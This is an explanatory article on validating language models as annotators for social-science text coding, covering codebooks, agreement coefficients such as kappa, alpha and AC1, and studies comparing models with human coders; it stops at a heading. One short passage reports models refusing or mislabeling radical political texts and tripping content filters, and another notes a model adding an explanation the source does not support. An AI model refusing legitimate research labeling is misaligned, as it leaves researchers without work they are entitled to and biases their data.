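# Validating language models as annotators for scientific measurement

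## Text labels as measurements

Text annotation, or coding, means assigning labels to pieces of text under written rules so that researchers can count and compare their contents. Political scientists code news reports for protests and party manifestos for policy positions, and communication scholars code online comments for incivility. People, often students or crowd workers, long did this coding, but since 2023 researchers have increasingly used large language models. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in reply to written instructions and cost far less than a team of coders. Researchers then use the labels in tables and regressions like any other data. Validating the labels means gathering evidence that they measure what the researcher takes them to measure.

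### From a news report to an estimate

*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) works through the example of a political scientist who thinks that large peaceful protests turn voters against a government. To test this idea, the researcher needs to know whether each article in a news archive describes a protest. Protest is the construct, the concept that the labels should measure.

A codebook contains the written definitions and rules that determine which label a text gets. Halterman and Keith compared the rules for "protest" in four codebooks. These were the codebooks for ACE, a programme on extracting information from text; ACLED, a widely used hand-coded dataset on political violence and protest; CAMEO, the scheme behind several machine-coded event datasets; and the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), which records protests in the United States.

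| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest crowd | "a large number" | three people | no minimum, by implication | no minimum |
| Violence by protesters | counts | does not count | "riot" subclass | counts |
| Rally for a policy | no rule | does not count | diplomatic cooperation | "rally" |
| Labour strike | counts | does not count | subclass of protest | not coded, for lack of resources |

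A report of angry youths smashing shop windows is labeled a protest under the CCC rules but gets a different label under ACLED's. Neither label is a mistake, because the projects were designed to measure different things.

A coder, whether a person or a language model, then applies the codebook to each text. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give an example that uses a real news item from Pakistan and the codebook of a dataset on political violence there. The codebook has twelve categories, each with an exact label, a short definition, clarifications of what does and does not belong, and example texts. A "riot" is a clash in which no side is a state force. A "violent political demonstration" is a crowd that gathers over a political event and ends in violence, whoever starts it. In the news item, Shia schoolboys demonstrated for the release of a student whom the Rangers, a paramilitary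 force, had detained. They were about to disperse after talks with the police when they met Rangers at a barricade, and "scuffles and firing" followed. Mistral-7B, a small model with freely downloadable weights, labeled the item a "violent political demonstration", which fits the codebook's definition.

The model also explained that both the crowd and the Rangers had started the violence, but the news item does not establish that. This unsupported claim does not affect the label under the Pakistani codebook, because the rule covers violence from either side. Under ACLED's definition, the label depends on whether the marchers fought, because a march still counts as a protest if soldiers fire on it but not if its members fight.

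The researcher uses the labels to calculate a downstream estimate, such as the share of articles that report a protest, the difference between two regions, or a regression coefficient that links protests to votes. Mistakes from every earlier step affect this estimate. Halterman and Keith divide them into conceptualization errors, where the codebook lacks a rule that matters, and operationalization errors, where the coder misapplies an adequate codebook. A better coder reduces only operationalization errors. In Halterman and Keith's simulations, peaceful protests raised the outcome slightly and violent ones lowered it sharply. When the codebook had no rule on violence, the estimate stayed wrong however accurate the model's labels were. A statistical correction with 1,000 expert labels (labels by qualified people that serve as the reference for judging a model) did not fix it, because the simulated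 experts had worked from the same incomplete codebook.

### Reliability, validity and kinds of error

Intercoder reliability is how consistently coders working independently from the same codebook assign the same labels. If two students code the same 100 articles and agree on 95, they appear reliable, but some of that agreement may be due to chance. Researchers therefore usually report a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance from the coders' label frequencies. Validity is how well the labels capture the construct. If both students count football crowds as protests, they can agree perfectly even though their labels are not a valid measure of protest.

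Random errors in labels follow no pattern and tend to cancel in totals, as when a tired coder misses a few protests and wrongly marks about as many other events. Systematic errors lean in one direction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) describes a model that scored ten conversations from 0 to 2 for how specifically a student had described a study goal. The model matched the experts on three conversations and scored the other seven exactly one point too high, so its average was 1.7, compared with 1.0 for the experts. If the seven errors had been scattered evenly up and down, the average would have stayed close to 1.0. The model's written reasoning for one of the seven suggested that it had credited the goal for being measurable and actionable, which are separate qualities from being specific.

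Random error can bias regression estimates. In a simulated regression with a true slope of 0.50, Fang and colleagues found that random noise in the predictor reduced the estimated slope to 0.29. A constant upward shift in every score left the slope at 0.49 but made the scores themselves misleading.

Differential error is systematic error whose size differs between the groups, places or periods under comparison. A model that detects nine in ten protests in the capital's newspapers but six in ten in the provincial press will overstate the capital's share of protests. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, found this kind of error in Perspective, a toxicity classifier from the Alphabet subsidiary Jigsaw. They compared its output with human labels on 448,000 comments from news sites. Perspective was right 92% of the time,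 but it wrongly flagged comments as toxic more often when the commenter disclosed a racial or ethnic identity, though the correlation was small (0.12). TeBlunthuis and colleagues judge the tool accurate enough for content moderators, but in a study of how toxicity relates to identity, this error biases the comparison the researcher wants to make.

### Prevalence, precision, recall and F1

An invented archive makes the standard measures concrete. It holds 10,000 articles, of which 500 describe a protest under the chosen codebook. The prevalence of protest, meaning the share of texts that belong to the category, is 5%. A model labels 600 articles as protests and is right about 400 of them. Precision is the share of texts with the label that deserve it: 400 out of 600, or 0.67. Recall is the share of deserving texts that get the label: 400 out of 500, or 0.80. F1 balances the two:

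F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here the F1 for "protest" is 0.73. When a codebook has several categories, researchers often report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores. If "not a protest" is the second category, with an F1 of 0.98, the macro-F1 is 0.86. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 97%, but a model that never answered "protest" would reach 95%.

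A second model labels only 400 articles as protests and is right about 327, so its F1 is also 0.73. But the first model's labels put the prevalence of protest at 6% and the second's at 4%, and F1 alone doesn't show whether a model overestimates or underestimates prevalence. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), which used models to code public discussion of homelessness, also reported the gap between model and human prevalence because the project's municipal partners wanted to know whether the models inflated the rate of hostile posts.

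### When the coder is a language model

When a language model labels text, the measuring instrument consists of the model version, the prompt (the written instructions and the text), the settings, and the rule for turning the output into a label, rather than a codebook and trained coders. Changing any of these changes the instrument. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) labeled the same 3,000 tweets with seven models under twelve reasonable task designs, and the share labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

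The name "ChatGPT" is too vague to identify a measuring instrument. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues point out in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (July 2026) that it covers several models, each with dated versions. The same version can also behave differently through a website and through a programming interface, because the provider may add hidden instructions to one of them. Results also depend on settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the output. Outputs can still vary with temperature at zero, and some models, including GPT-5, no longer let users set it. Companies also alter or withdraw models without notice, so the model used for a published measurement may no longer be available.

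The rule for reading a label from the model's answer is easy to neglect. In the Pakistani example, Halterman and Keith matched the beginning of the output against the list of valid labels and discarded the rest. Searching the whole output for a category name could have returned "riot", because the explanation ended by noting that the event was not a riot. Fang and colleagues recommend structured output, which forces the response into a format such as a single whole number between 0 and 2.

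Sometimes a model gives no usable answer. Developers train models to avoid controversial subjects, and Törnberg warns in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) that such models may refuse to label radical political messages or may label them badly. The rate of unusable responses varies widely. Reiter and colleagues got one in 756,000, on tweets full of insults. *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024) reports an experiment with three older models in which the rate of usable answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Most of the models gave fewer usable answers when asked for numerical scores instead of labels.

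Researchers have to decide how to handle texts the model fails to label. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026), a survey of published practice, describes one team that dropped the texts that had triggered a content filter and another that queried the model repeatedly until it returned a number. Either choice is safe only if these texts resemble the others. If reports of violent protests trigger the filter more often than reports of peaceful ones, dropping them biases the count where a codebook is most contentious.

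A model also doesn't ask for clarification. Human coders in a pilot round ask whether strikes count or how many people make a protest, which forces the researcher to write the missing rule. A model given only the word "protest" will return plausible labels for the whole archive, a hazard that Halterman and Keith call silent failure. Törnberg notes that people remember the texts they have already coded and let their definitions drift, whereas a model normally handles each text separately. But the model's mistakes are consistent too. Its bias affects every document it labels, and if a whole field adopts the same model, the field's studies can all share that bias.

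### How researchers validate model labels now

Desai and colleagues collected 2,143 papers published between 2022 and September 2025 in eight leading journals in political science, psychology, sociology and general behavioural science. They found 27 papers in which researchers had prompted a language model to measure a social concept, with 50 measurement tasks in total. The model labeled or scored existing material in 47 of the tasks and simulated survey respondents in the other three.

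The papers reported no validation for eight tasks, and five of those tasks produced measurements for the paper's main analysis. Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one type, nearly always a comparison with another measurement of the same concept, most often human labels. The value of such a comparison depends on the quality of the reference. Some papers did not report how well their human coders agreed with one another, and others reported only low or moderate agreement. Seven papers used off-the-shelf software as the reference, such as LIWC, which counts words from fixed lists, and five of the seven never checked that the software worked on their own material.

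Some checks also used very small samples, including one of 50 posts out of 68,000. If 2% of the posts belonged to the category of interest, a random sample of that size would contain one of them on average, which is too few to estimate recall.

The survey found that the earlier steps were no stronger. For 29 of the 50 tasks, the prompt named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. Only four prompts stated what to include and exclude. Researchers explained how they extracted an answer from the model's output for six tasks, and how they handled unusable answers for 21.

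These figures count only reported checks, so some checks may be missing. Two people each coded half of the papers, and one reviewed the other's work, so the finer categories rest largely on one person's judgment. The 27 papers are also early, and all predate the checklist from Feuerriegel and colleagues, which lists human validation of model outputs among its 14 items. But they appeared in prominent journals, and the pattern is older than language models. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used classifiers trained on hand-labeled examples. Of these, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only 19% stated that the classifier had mislabeled texts in ways that might introduce error, and only one corrected for it.

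Fang and colleagues advise researchers to set the level of agreement they need before annotation starts, based on how they will use the labels. Someone using a model to pick out articles for a person to read needs high recall but can accept low precision. Someone estimating the share of protest reports can tolerate many mistakes, provided that false alarms and misses are about equal in number. Someone comparing regions needs the error rates to be similar in each region. No single score covers all of these requirements, so the evidence needed to validate a set of model labels depends on how the researcher intends to use them.

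## What agreement coefficients measure

Researchers usually use one number, an agreement coefficient, to summarize how closely a model's labels match an expert's. Statisticians devised the common coefficients for pairs of human judges, such as two doctors diagnosing the same patients, and the formulas are the same when one judge is a program.

Suppose an expert labels 1,000 texts and finds 100 positive, meaning that they report a protest. Model 1 finds 70 of those 100, misses 30 and wrongly flags 30 others. Model 2 finds 40, misses 60 and flags nothing wrongly. The simplest measure is percent agreement:

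percent agreement = texts with matching labels / all texts

Each model differs from the expert on 60 texts, so both score 0.94. But Model 1 labels 100 texts positive, the same number as the expert, while Model 2 labels 40 positive.

### Three definitions of chance

Percent agreement also includes luck. Two coders who each label 90% of texts positive without reading them will still agree on 82%, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Most coefficients therefore measure agreement above a baseline:

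coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An agreement coefficient is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as the baseline predicts. Menzner and Leidner (2026) explain in *Multi-Label Agreement* that the baseline, which is not observed, comes from a model of how coders would have labeled the texts without the agreement of interest, and that each coefficient has its own model.

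Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, assumes that the two coders label independently of each other but keep their own label frequencies. If coder A labels a share a of the texts positive and coder B a share b, then

chance agreement (kappa) = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Model 1 and the expert each label 10% of the texts positive, so chance agreement is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67. They would have disagreed on 180 texts by chance, and they disagreed on 120 fewer.

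Krippendorff's alpha, named after the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff, counts disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected between two labels drawn at random from all the coders' pooled labels. Model 1 and the expert together produced 2,000 labels, 200 of them positive, so the expected disagreement is 18%. The observed disagreement is 6%, which gives an alpha of 1 − 0.06/0.18 = 0.67. Alpha and kappa diverge when the coders' totals differ. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa calculates chance agreement from each coder's own label frequencies. Two coders who disagree about how common a category is then have lower expected agreement than two who agree about it, although their disagreement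 is itself a sign of unreliability.

The statistician Kilem Gwet rejected both baselines because they treat every label as if the coder might have assigned it at random. His coefficient, AC1, assumes that coders are sure about some texts and toss a fair coin on the rest. Chance agreement then means that the two coders agree and at least one of them tossed a coin. A coin toss produces a match half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of texts on which someone guessed. That share is unknown, and Gwet estimates it from the label totals. If p is the average share of positive labels across the two coders, his estimate is 4p(1 − p), which reaches 1 when the two labels are equally common and approaches 0 when one of them dominates. Half of that gives

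chance agreement (AC1) = 2p(1 − p)

For Model 1 this is 0.18, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.93.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 70 | 40 |
| Expert positive, model negative | 30 | 60 |
| Expert negative, model positive | 30 | 0 |
| Both negative | 870 | 900 |
| Positives the model reports | 100 | 40 |
| Percent agreement | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.67 | 0.55 |
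| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The choice of baseline matters much less when the two labels are about equally common. In Gwet's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of his handbook, two raters agree on 75 of 100 cases. One puts 55 cases in the first category and the other puts 40 there. Kappa is 0.51, and alpha and AC1 are both 0.50.

### Several coders, missing labels and ordered categories

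Cohen's kappa requires exactly two coders. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of coders and with missing data, and Hayes and Krippendorff argue largely on these grounds that it should be the standard in content analysis.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, demonstrates the calculation on 12 items and four coders, with 7 of the 48 possible labels missing. The method compares pairs of labels within each item. An item with m labels has m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each weighted 1/(m − 1), so the item adds m to the total weight. One item in the example received four different labels, which makes 12 mismatched pairs with a weight of one third each. Another item had only one label, so it has no pairs and is excluded, which leaves 40 usable labels.

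This tolerance of missing labels is a problem when the labels are missing in a pattern. When one expert is compared with one model, any text the model refuses to label has only the expert's label, so the calculation excludes it. If the model refuses the hard texts, alpha measures agreement only on the easy ones.

For ordered categories, the researcher weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the two labels and applies the same weights to the expected disagreement. With interval data, the distance is the numerical difference. With ranks, it is the number of labels between the two ranks plus half the labels at each of them. In Krippendorff's example, 9 labels have rank 1, 13 have rank 2 and 10 have rank 3. The distance between ranks 1 and 3 is 4.5 + 13 + 5 = 22.5, and its square is about 506. Ranks 1 and 2 are 11 apart, with a square of 121. Alpha for these data is 0.74 if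 the labels are treated as unordered categories, 0.82 as ranks and 0.85 as interval scores.

The choice of distance between labels can change alpha substantially. Hayes and Krippendorff had five people rate how 40 newspaper articles portrayed an election challenger, on a four-point scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Alpha was 0.48 when the ratings were treated as unordered categories and 0.76 when they were treated as ranks, since most disagreements were one step apart. An alpha for ordered labels therefore means little unless the researcher states which distance it uses. Distances that square the difference between two scores also ignore its direction, so a score one step too high counts the same as a score one step too low.

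### The prevalence paradox

Kappa and alpha can be low even when the coders agree on nearly every text, if one label is much more common than the other. This is called the prevalence paradox. If the expert had found 500 positives in the 1,000 texts instead of 100, and a model had again missed 30 and wrongly flagged 30, percent agreement would still be 0.94, but kappa, alpha and AC1 would all be 0.88. Chance would produce 500 disagreements with 500 positives but only 180 with 100 positives, so the same 60 disagreements are 12% of the number expected by chance in the first case and 33% in the second.

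In small samples, kappa can be zero even when raters agree on almost every item. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored AI models on several attributes. On one attribute they agreed about 13 of 14 models, and kappa was 0.00. The paper also reports 0.00 for an attribute on which they agreed about all 14, although the formula gives zero divided by zero if every score was identical. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media commentary on harms from AI, reports a kappa of 0.000 for subsets in which one annotator gave every item the same label.

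The sample's make-up can change a coefficient just as much. Suppose the researcher tests Model 2 on 500 positive and 500 negative texts instead of a random draw from the archive. The model still misses 60% of positives and has no false positives, but percent agreement drops from 0.94 to 0.70, kappa from 0.55 to 0.40, alpha from 0.54 to 0.34 and AC1 from 0.93 to 0.45. Fang and colleagues advise balancing the expert-labeled sample across categories so that a few common ones don't dominate the evaluation. That is sensible for finding errors in rare categories, but a coefficient from such a sample doesn't describe the whole archive.

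### The dispute over which coefficient to report

Critics of kappa say that its baseline doesn't describe what coders actually do. For Model 1, the baseline assumes that chance would produce agreement on 820 of the 1,000 texts. But most of the texts that both the expert and the model called negative may be match reports and weather forecasts, which no competent coder labels by guessing. Gwet accepts that some agreements arise by luck but argues that certainly not all of them do. His allies also point to results that look wrong to practitioners. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. One pair's kappa was 0.57 and its AC1 was 0.76. AC1 was closer to percent agreement, which is an advantage only if percent agreement is a fair summary.

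Defenders of kappa answer that the low values are informative. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) replies to Gwet by quoting the statistician Helena Kraemer and colleagues, who wrote that high reliability is very hard to achieve when the subjects are nearly all alike. If 13 of 14 items are the same, the raters have hardly any chance to show that they can tell items apart.

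Vach and Gerke (2023) point out in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that 2p(1 − p) is the rate at which two independent coders with the same label frequencies would disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. AC1 therefore rises as one label becomes more common, even though agreement by luck also becomes more likely. The two coders who label 90% of texts positive without reading them get a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78. Vach and Gerke also consider two coders who each label 90% of texts positive but disagree as often as those totals allow. These coders agree on 80% of texts and get a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76.

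The same weakness appears in the 1,000 texts. A program that answers "negative" every time agrees with the expert on 900 of them. Its kappa is 0 and its alpha is −0.05, but its AC1 is 0.89. AC1 is even slightly higher for Model 2 (0.931) than for Model 1 (0.927).

A third camp would return to percent agreement. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that measured real agreement and chance agreement separately. The researchers recombined individual coders' work into 384 coding sessions and checked how well seven coefficients predicted each session's true reliability. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (2024), summarizes the results. Percent agreement accounted for 84% of the variation in true reliability. Kappa,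 alpha and their close relative Scott's pi accounted for 31%, and they tracked how evenly the labels were spread almost as closely (29%). Their estimates of chance agreement were also negatively related to actual chance agreement.

These results are a problem for anyone who reports kappa or alpha alone. But they concern average performance across sessions in one experiment, where the spread of labels had no effect on true reliability. They don't help in choosing between Model 1 and Model 2, which have the same percent agreement.

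The case for alpha or kappa over AC1 is stronger when the rare category is the one under study, as with protests in a news archive, because AC1 can't show whether a model detects protests if it gives 0.89 to a model that finds none. When the task is to confirm absence, as in an inspection checklist with few defects, agreement on negatives matters and a low kappa may mislead. Menzner and Leidner recommend that researchers name their main coefficient before seeing the results, so they can't pick the most flattering one. They also recommend publishing the raw agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative coefficient.

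### Where 0.67 and 0.80 come from

Both cut-offs for alpha come from Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis, first published in 1980. He requires an alpha of at least 0.80 but lets researchers tentatively accept data with an alpha of at least 0.667. Software manuals repeat these cut-offs. For example, *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for the text-coding program ATLAS.ti, tells users to reject data below 0.667 and in most cases to regard an alpha of 0.800 as reliable.

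Both cut-offs are judgments about how much error is tolerable and don't follow from the formula. How much error is tolerable depends on what the researcher does with the labels. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), who tested the 0.8 cut-off for computational linguistics, note that content analysts in the 1970s used their data to correlate two variables, while computational linguists use hand-coded data in a completely different way.

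The best-known scale for kappa has no firmer basis. In 1977, Richard Landis and Gary Koch labeled values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect", but they acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Model 1's 0.67 is "substantial" on their scale but only just reaches Krippendorff's lower limit. Researchers often apply these labels to AC1 too, which would make Model 2 "almost perfect" although it misses 60% of the protests. Vach and Gerke reject this practice because AC1 is systematically higher than kappa.

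A researcher can instead work out what a given coefficient value implies for their own study. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, did this for time measurements taken from video. They averaged three experts' measurements to make a reference set of 300, then added different mixtures of systematic and random error to create 4,900 hypothetical evaluators. The simulation showed how much error corresponded to each level of agreement, so they could set an agreement threshold based on how much error was acceptable for the task.

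### How wide the interval is with 100 texts

An agreement coefficient calculated from a sample is an estimate, so comparing it with a cut-off means little without a margin of error. Researchers usually estimate this margin with the bootstrap. They draw texts at random, with replacement, from the labeled sample until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculate the coefficient. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

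Suppose the expert had labeled only 100 texts and Model 1 had performed in the same proportions, finding 7 positives, missing 3, wrongly flagging 3 and agreeing with the expert on 87 negatives. Alpha is again 0.67, but the 95% bootstrap interval runs from about 0.36 to about 0.89, so the true alpha could be well below Krippendorff's lower limit or well above his upper limit. The interval is so wide because only 13 of the 100 texts were labeled positive by either the expert or the model. With all 1,000 texts it narrows to about 0.59 to 0.74, which still includes the lower limit.

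In *Comparative Evaluation of a New Autonomous AI Agent Versus Frontier LLMs*, three people rated the quality of 100 AI-written information sheets on childhood illnesses. Single-rater agreement, measured with an intraclass correlation (a related coefficient for numerical scores), was 0.24, with a bootstrap interval from 0.10 to 0.37. The paper had previously reported a kappa of 0.91 for these ratings but withdrew it.

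Hayes and Krippendorff's interval for their 40 newspaper articles was much narrower, from 0.71 to 0.81. They had more coders per text, and their coders used all four steps of the scale. Their procedure also resampled 239 pairs of judgments rather than 40 articles. Pairs from the same article are not independent, so resampling whole articles would probably have widened the interval. They also estimated a 95% probability that the true alpha was below 0.80 and about a 1% probability that it was below 0.70. Reporting these probabilities is a more useful way to apply a cut-off than checking whether the estimate is above it.

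### What a coefficient leaves out

Each of these coefficients stays the same if the expert and the model swap labels. A model that reports 40 protests where the expert finds 100 gets the same scores as a model that reports 100 where the expert finds 40. The researcher decides which labels count as correct by choosing one set as the reference.

Agreement coefficients also don't measure the direction of errors. Alpha is lower for Model 2 than for Model 1, but it doesn't always penalize one-sided errors. Suppose Model 3 finds all 100 protests and wrongly flags 60 other texts. Its percent agreement is also 0.94. It reports 160 protests, 60% too many, yet its alpha is 0.73, higher than the 0.67 of Model 1, which reports the correct total. The extra positive labels raise the expected disagreement, so 60 errors reduce alpha less.

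Mistakes that two coders share, such as those caused by a gap in the codebook, count as agreement and raise the coefficient. Two language models trained on similar text, or two students trained by the same person, can agree closely because they make the same mistakes.

Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues argue in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* that some texts support more than one correct reading, so careful coders can disagree without either being wrong. A low agreement coefficient may therefore reflect the texts more than the coders.

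Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to separate these causes for ordered labels. They give the model's task to two people who did not help make the reference labels, and compare how often the people and the model are off by one step or by more. If people are one step off on 10% of texts and the model on 30%, the method attributes a quarter of the model's one-step errors (10 / (10 + 30)) to the ambiguity of the task and the rest to the model. This split is assumed rather than measured. When people and the model err equally often, the method attributes half of the model's errors to the task, whether or not they err on the same texts. Even so, the two error rates are more informative than a single kappa.

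The full table of label counts, with expert labels as rows and model labels as columns, is the most useful thing to publish beside a coefficient. The four counts for Model 1 are enough to recalculate every coefficient above, along with precision and recall. Each coder's label totals show that Model 2 assigned 40 positive labels and Model 3 assigned 160. Menzner and Leidner also recommend inspecting agreement on positives and negatives separately. Positive agreement, which for two coders equals the F1 of the positive label, is 0.70 for Model 1, 0.57 for Model 2 and 0.77 for Model 3, while negative agreement is 0.97 for all three.

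The researcher should also state how they drew the sample and give the bootstrap interval. A study that compares regions or periods needs a separate table for each region or period, because alpha over all the texts can be high even when error rates differ between these groups.

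## Comparing language models with human coders

The most direct way to judge a language model as a coder is to give people the same texts and compare the labels. In 2023 Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli compared ChatGPT with crowd workers, people who label texts online for small payments. The tasks covered relevance, stance, topic and frame (the angle from which a text presents an issue). On four datasets ChatGPT was more accurate than the crowd workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost per text, as Haman (2026) recounts in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*

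Researchers have since compared newer models with stronger human coders. *Large language models outperform expert coders and supervised classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024) compared GPT-4 with experts and crowd workers at identifying a politician's party from a single message. GPT-4 beat both groups, with an accuracy of 0.934 on American politicians. Party membership is on record, so the correct answers didn't depend on anyone's judgment, but few constructs can be checked this way. *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues) used expert labels as the reference instead. On five tasks with Spanish news articles, including identifying nuanced political criticism, the models reproduced the experts' labels better than outsourced coders did.

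Models also do well at placing political texts on policy scales. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026), a post on the website of the *American Journal of Political Science*, reports correlations of about 0.87 to 0.92 between model estimates and expert surveys on six policy dimensions. The researchers would expect two independent expert surveys to agree only slightly better. But a correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it would be the same if the model placed every text one point too far to the left.

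Other comparisons were unfavorable to the models. Haman's literature review cites work in which models did worse than human coders at identifying frames, and work on ethnographic excerpts in which their accuracy was far too low to be usable, even for features that people coded consistently. Pangakis and Wolken (2024) objected in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that the favorable early studies covered few tasks and used public datasets that were probably in the models' training data. They tested GPT-4 on 27 tasks built from non-public data, and they argue that researchers should validate a model separately for every task.

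### Fourteen studies coded by people and models

Most of these comparisons treat the human label as correct, but a mismatch may mean that the model is wrong, that the person is wrong, or that the text allows both readings. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, avoided this problem by comparing models with people the same way they compared people with one another. They chose 13 published studies from three leading political science journals and added a fourteenth, on whether governments frame climate change as a security threat, as a hard case because the concept is rare and difficult to define. From each study they took one yes-or-no concept and 100 random texts, then wrote a codebook from the article's description with help from GPT-5.5.

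Thirteen models, ranging in age from Mistral-7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labeled the same texts as three researchers, all PhD students with training in political science. The researchers worked alone and did not discuss difficult cases, because discussion would have given them information that the models lacked.

The three human coders often disagreed. Their alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament, where any two of them agreed on 53% of texts, about the rate expected by chance. Only three of the 14 tasks reached Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667. Nakamura and colleagues split the tasks at an alpha of 0.4, with seven on each side.

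| | Seven more reliable tasks | Seven less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between people and models, without Mistral-7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' match with one person when the other two agreed | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Models' match with one person when the other two disagreed | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Disagreement among models when the people were unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
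| Disagreement among models when the people were split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

All the models except Mistral-7B agreed with the people roughly as well as the people agreed with one another, although the weakest of these models fell 0.14 short on the more reliable tasks. On the less reliable tasks, the models agreed with the people slightly more than the people agreed with one another. A coder who made fewer mistakes than the people would produce this pattern. If two people each label 80% of texts correctly and make their mistakes independently, they match on 68% of texts, but a coder who never makes a mistake matches each of them on 80%. A model that made the mistakes most people make would also match each person more often than people match each other, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

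The last four rows of the table show which texts the disagreements were on. Nakamura and colleagues set aside one person at a time and checked whether the other two agreed on each text. The models matched the person set aside much less often when the other two disagreed. With yes-or-no labels, the person set aside must then match one of the other two, so 0.66 and 0.65 are the rates at which the models matched a two-to-one majority. The measure of disagreement among the 13 models is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share that answered yes. It is 0 if all the models agree, 0.26 if two dissent and close to 0.5 if they split evenly. It was about three times as high on texts that divided the people as on texts they agreed on.

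Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or coding rules. They found that a clearer codebook raised agreement on one task, and they propose bounds that account for the remaining ambiguity in later estimates. But ambiguity doesn't rule out systematic error. In an archive with few protests, most texts that people agree on are obvious negatives, which any competent coder will label the same way. People disagree about borderline texts. A model that counted every borderline text as a protest would also disagree with people mainly on those texts, and it would inflate the total.

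### Crowd workers, specialists and the limits of the study

Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 American crowd workers, about 11 for each task, and blocked copying and pasting to make it harder for them to use a chatbot. Each worker labeled 20 texts from one study, the ten the models agreed on most and the ten they agreed on least. The crowd workers agreed with the PhD students much less than the models did.

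For two of the studies, five political scientists with relevant expertise labeled the same 20 texts as the crowd workers. On texts that were easy for the models, the specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time, as did the PhD students. The crowd workers agreed only 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Outperforming crowd workers, as ChatGPT did in 2023, is therefore weak evidence that a model can replace a careful coder. On the difficult texts, the specialists agreed only 60% of the time, so expertise did not resolve these cases.

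The researchers acknowledge that they received no training, coded no pilot sample and didn't reconcile their differences, so their benchmark probably understates what a trained team would achieve. They describe the study as a comparison under a common coding framework, not a test against trained experts. They also acknowledge that they weren't specialists in all 14 subjects and wrote most codebooks from the articles' descriptions alone.

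With only 100 texts per study, alpha is also imprecise when positives are rare. In four of the studies, the human coders agreed on more than 85% of texts but had an alpha below 0.45.

To check their codebooks, Nakamura and colleagues repeated the exercise with the original instructions from three other projects. On party manifestos, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had an alpha of about 0.44 with the original coders, who had 0.45 among themselves. On nostalgic rhetoric, GPT-5.5 reached 0.54 and the original coders 0.56. On the Pakistani news items, which had twelve categories, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.64 and 0.67 with the published labels, well above the PhD students' 0.46. The models may be better than the students at applying a long codebook. The labels may also have been in their training data, since the dataset dates from 2015.

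### A similar study with low agreement

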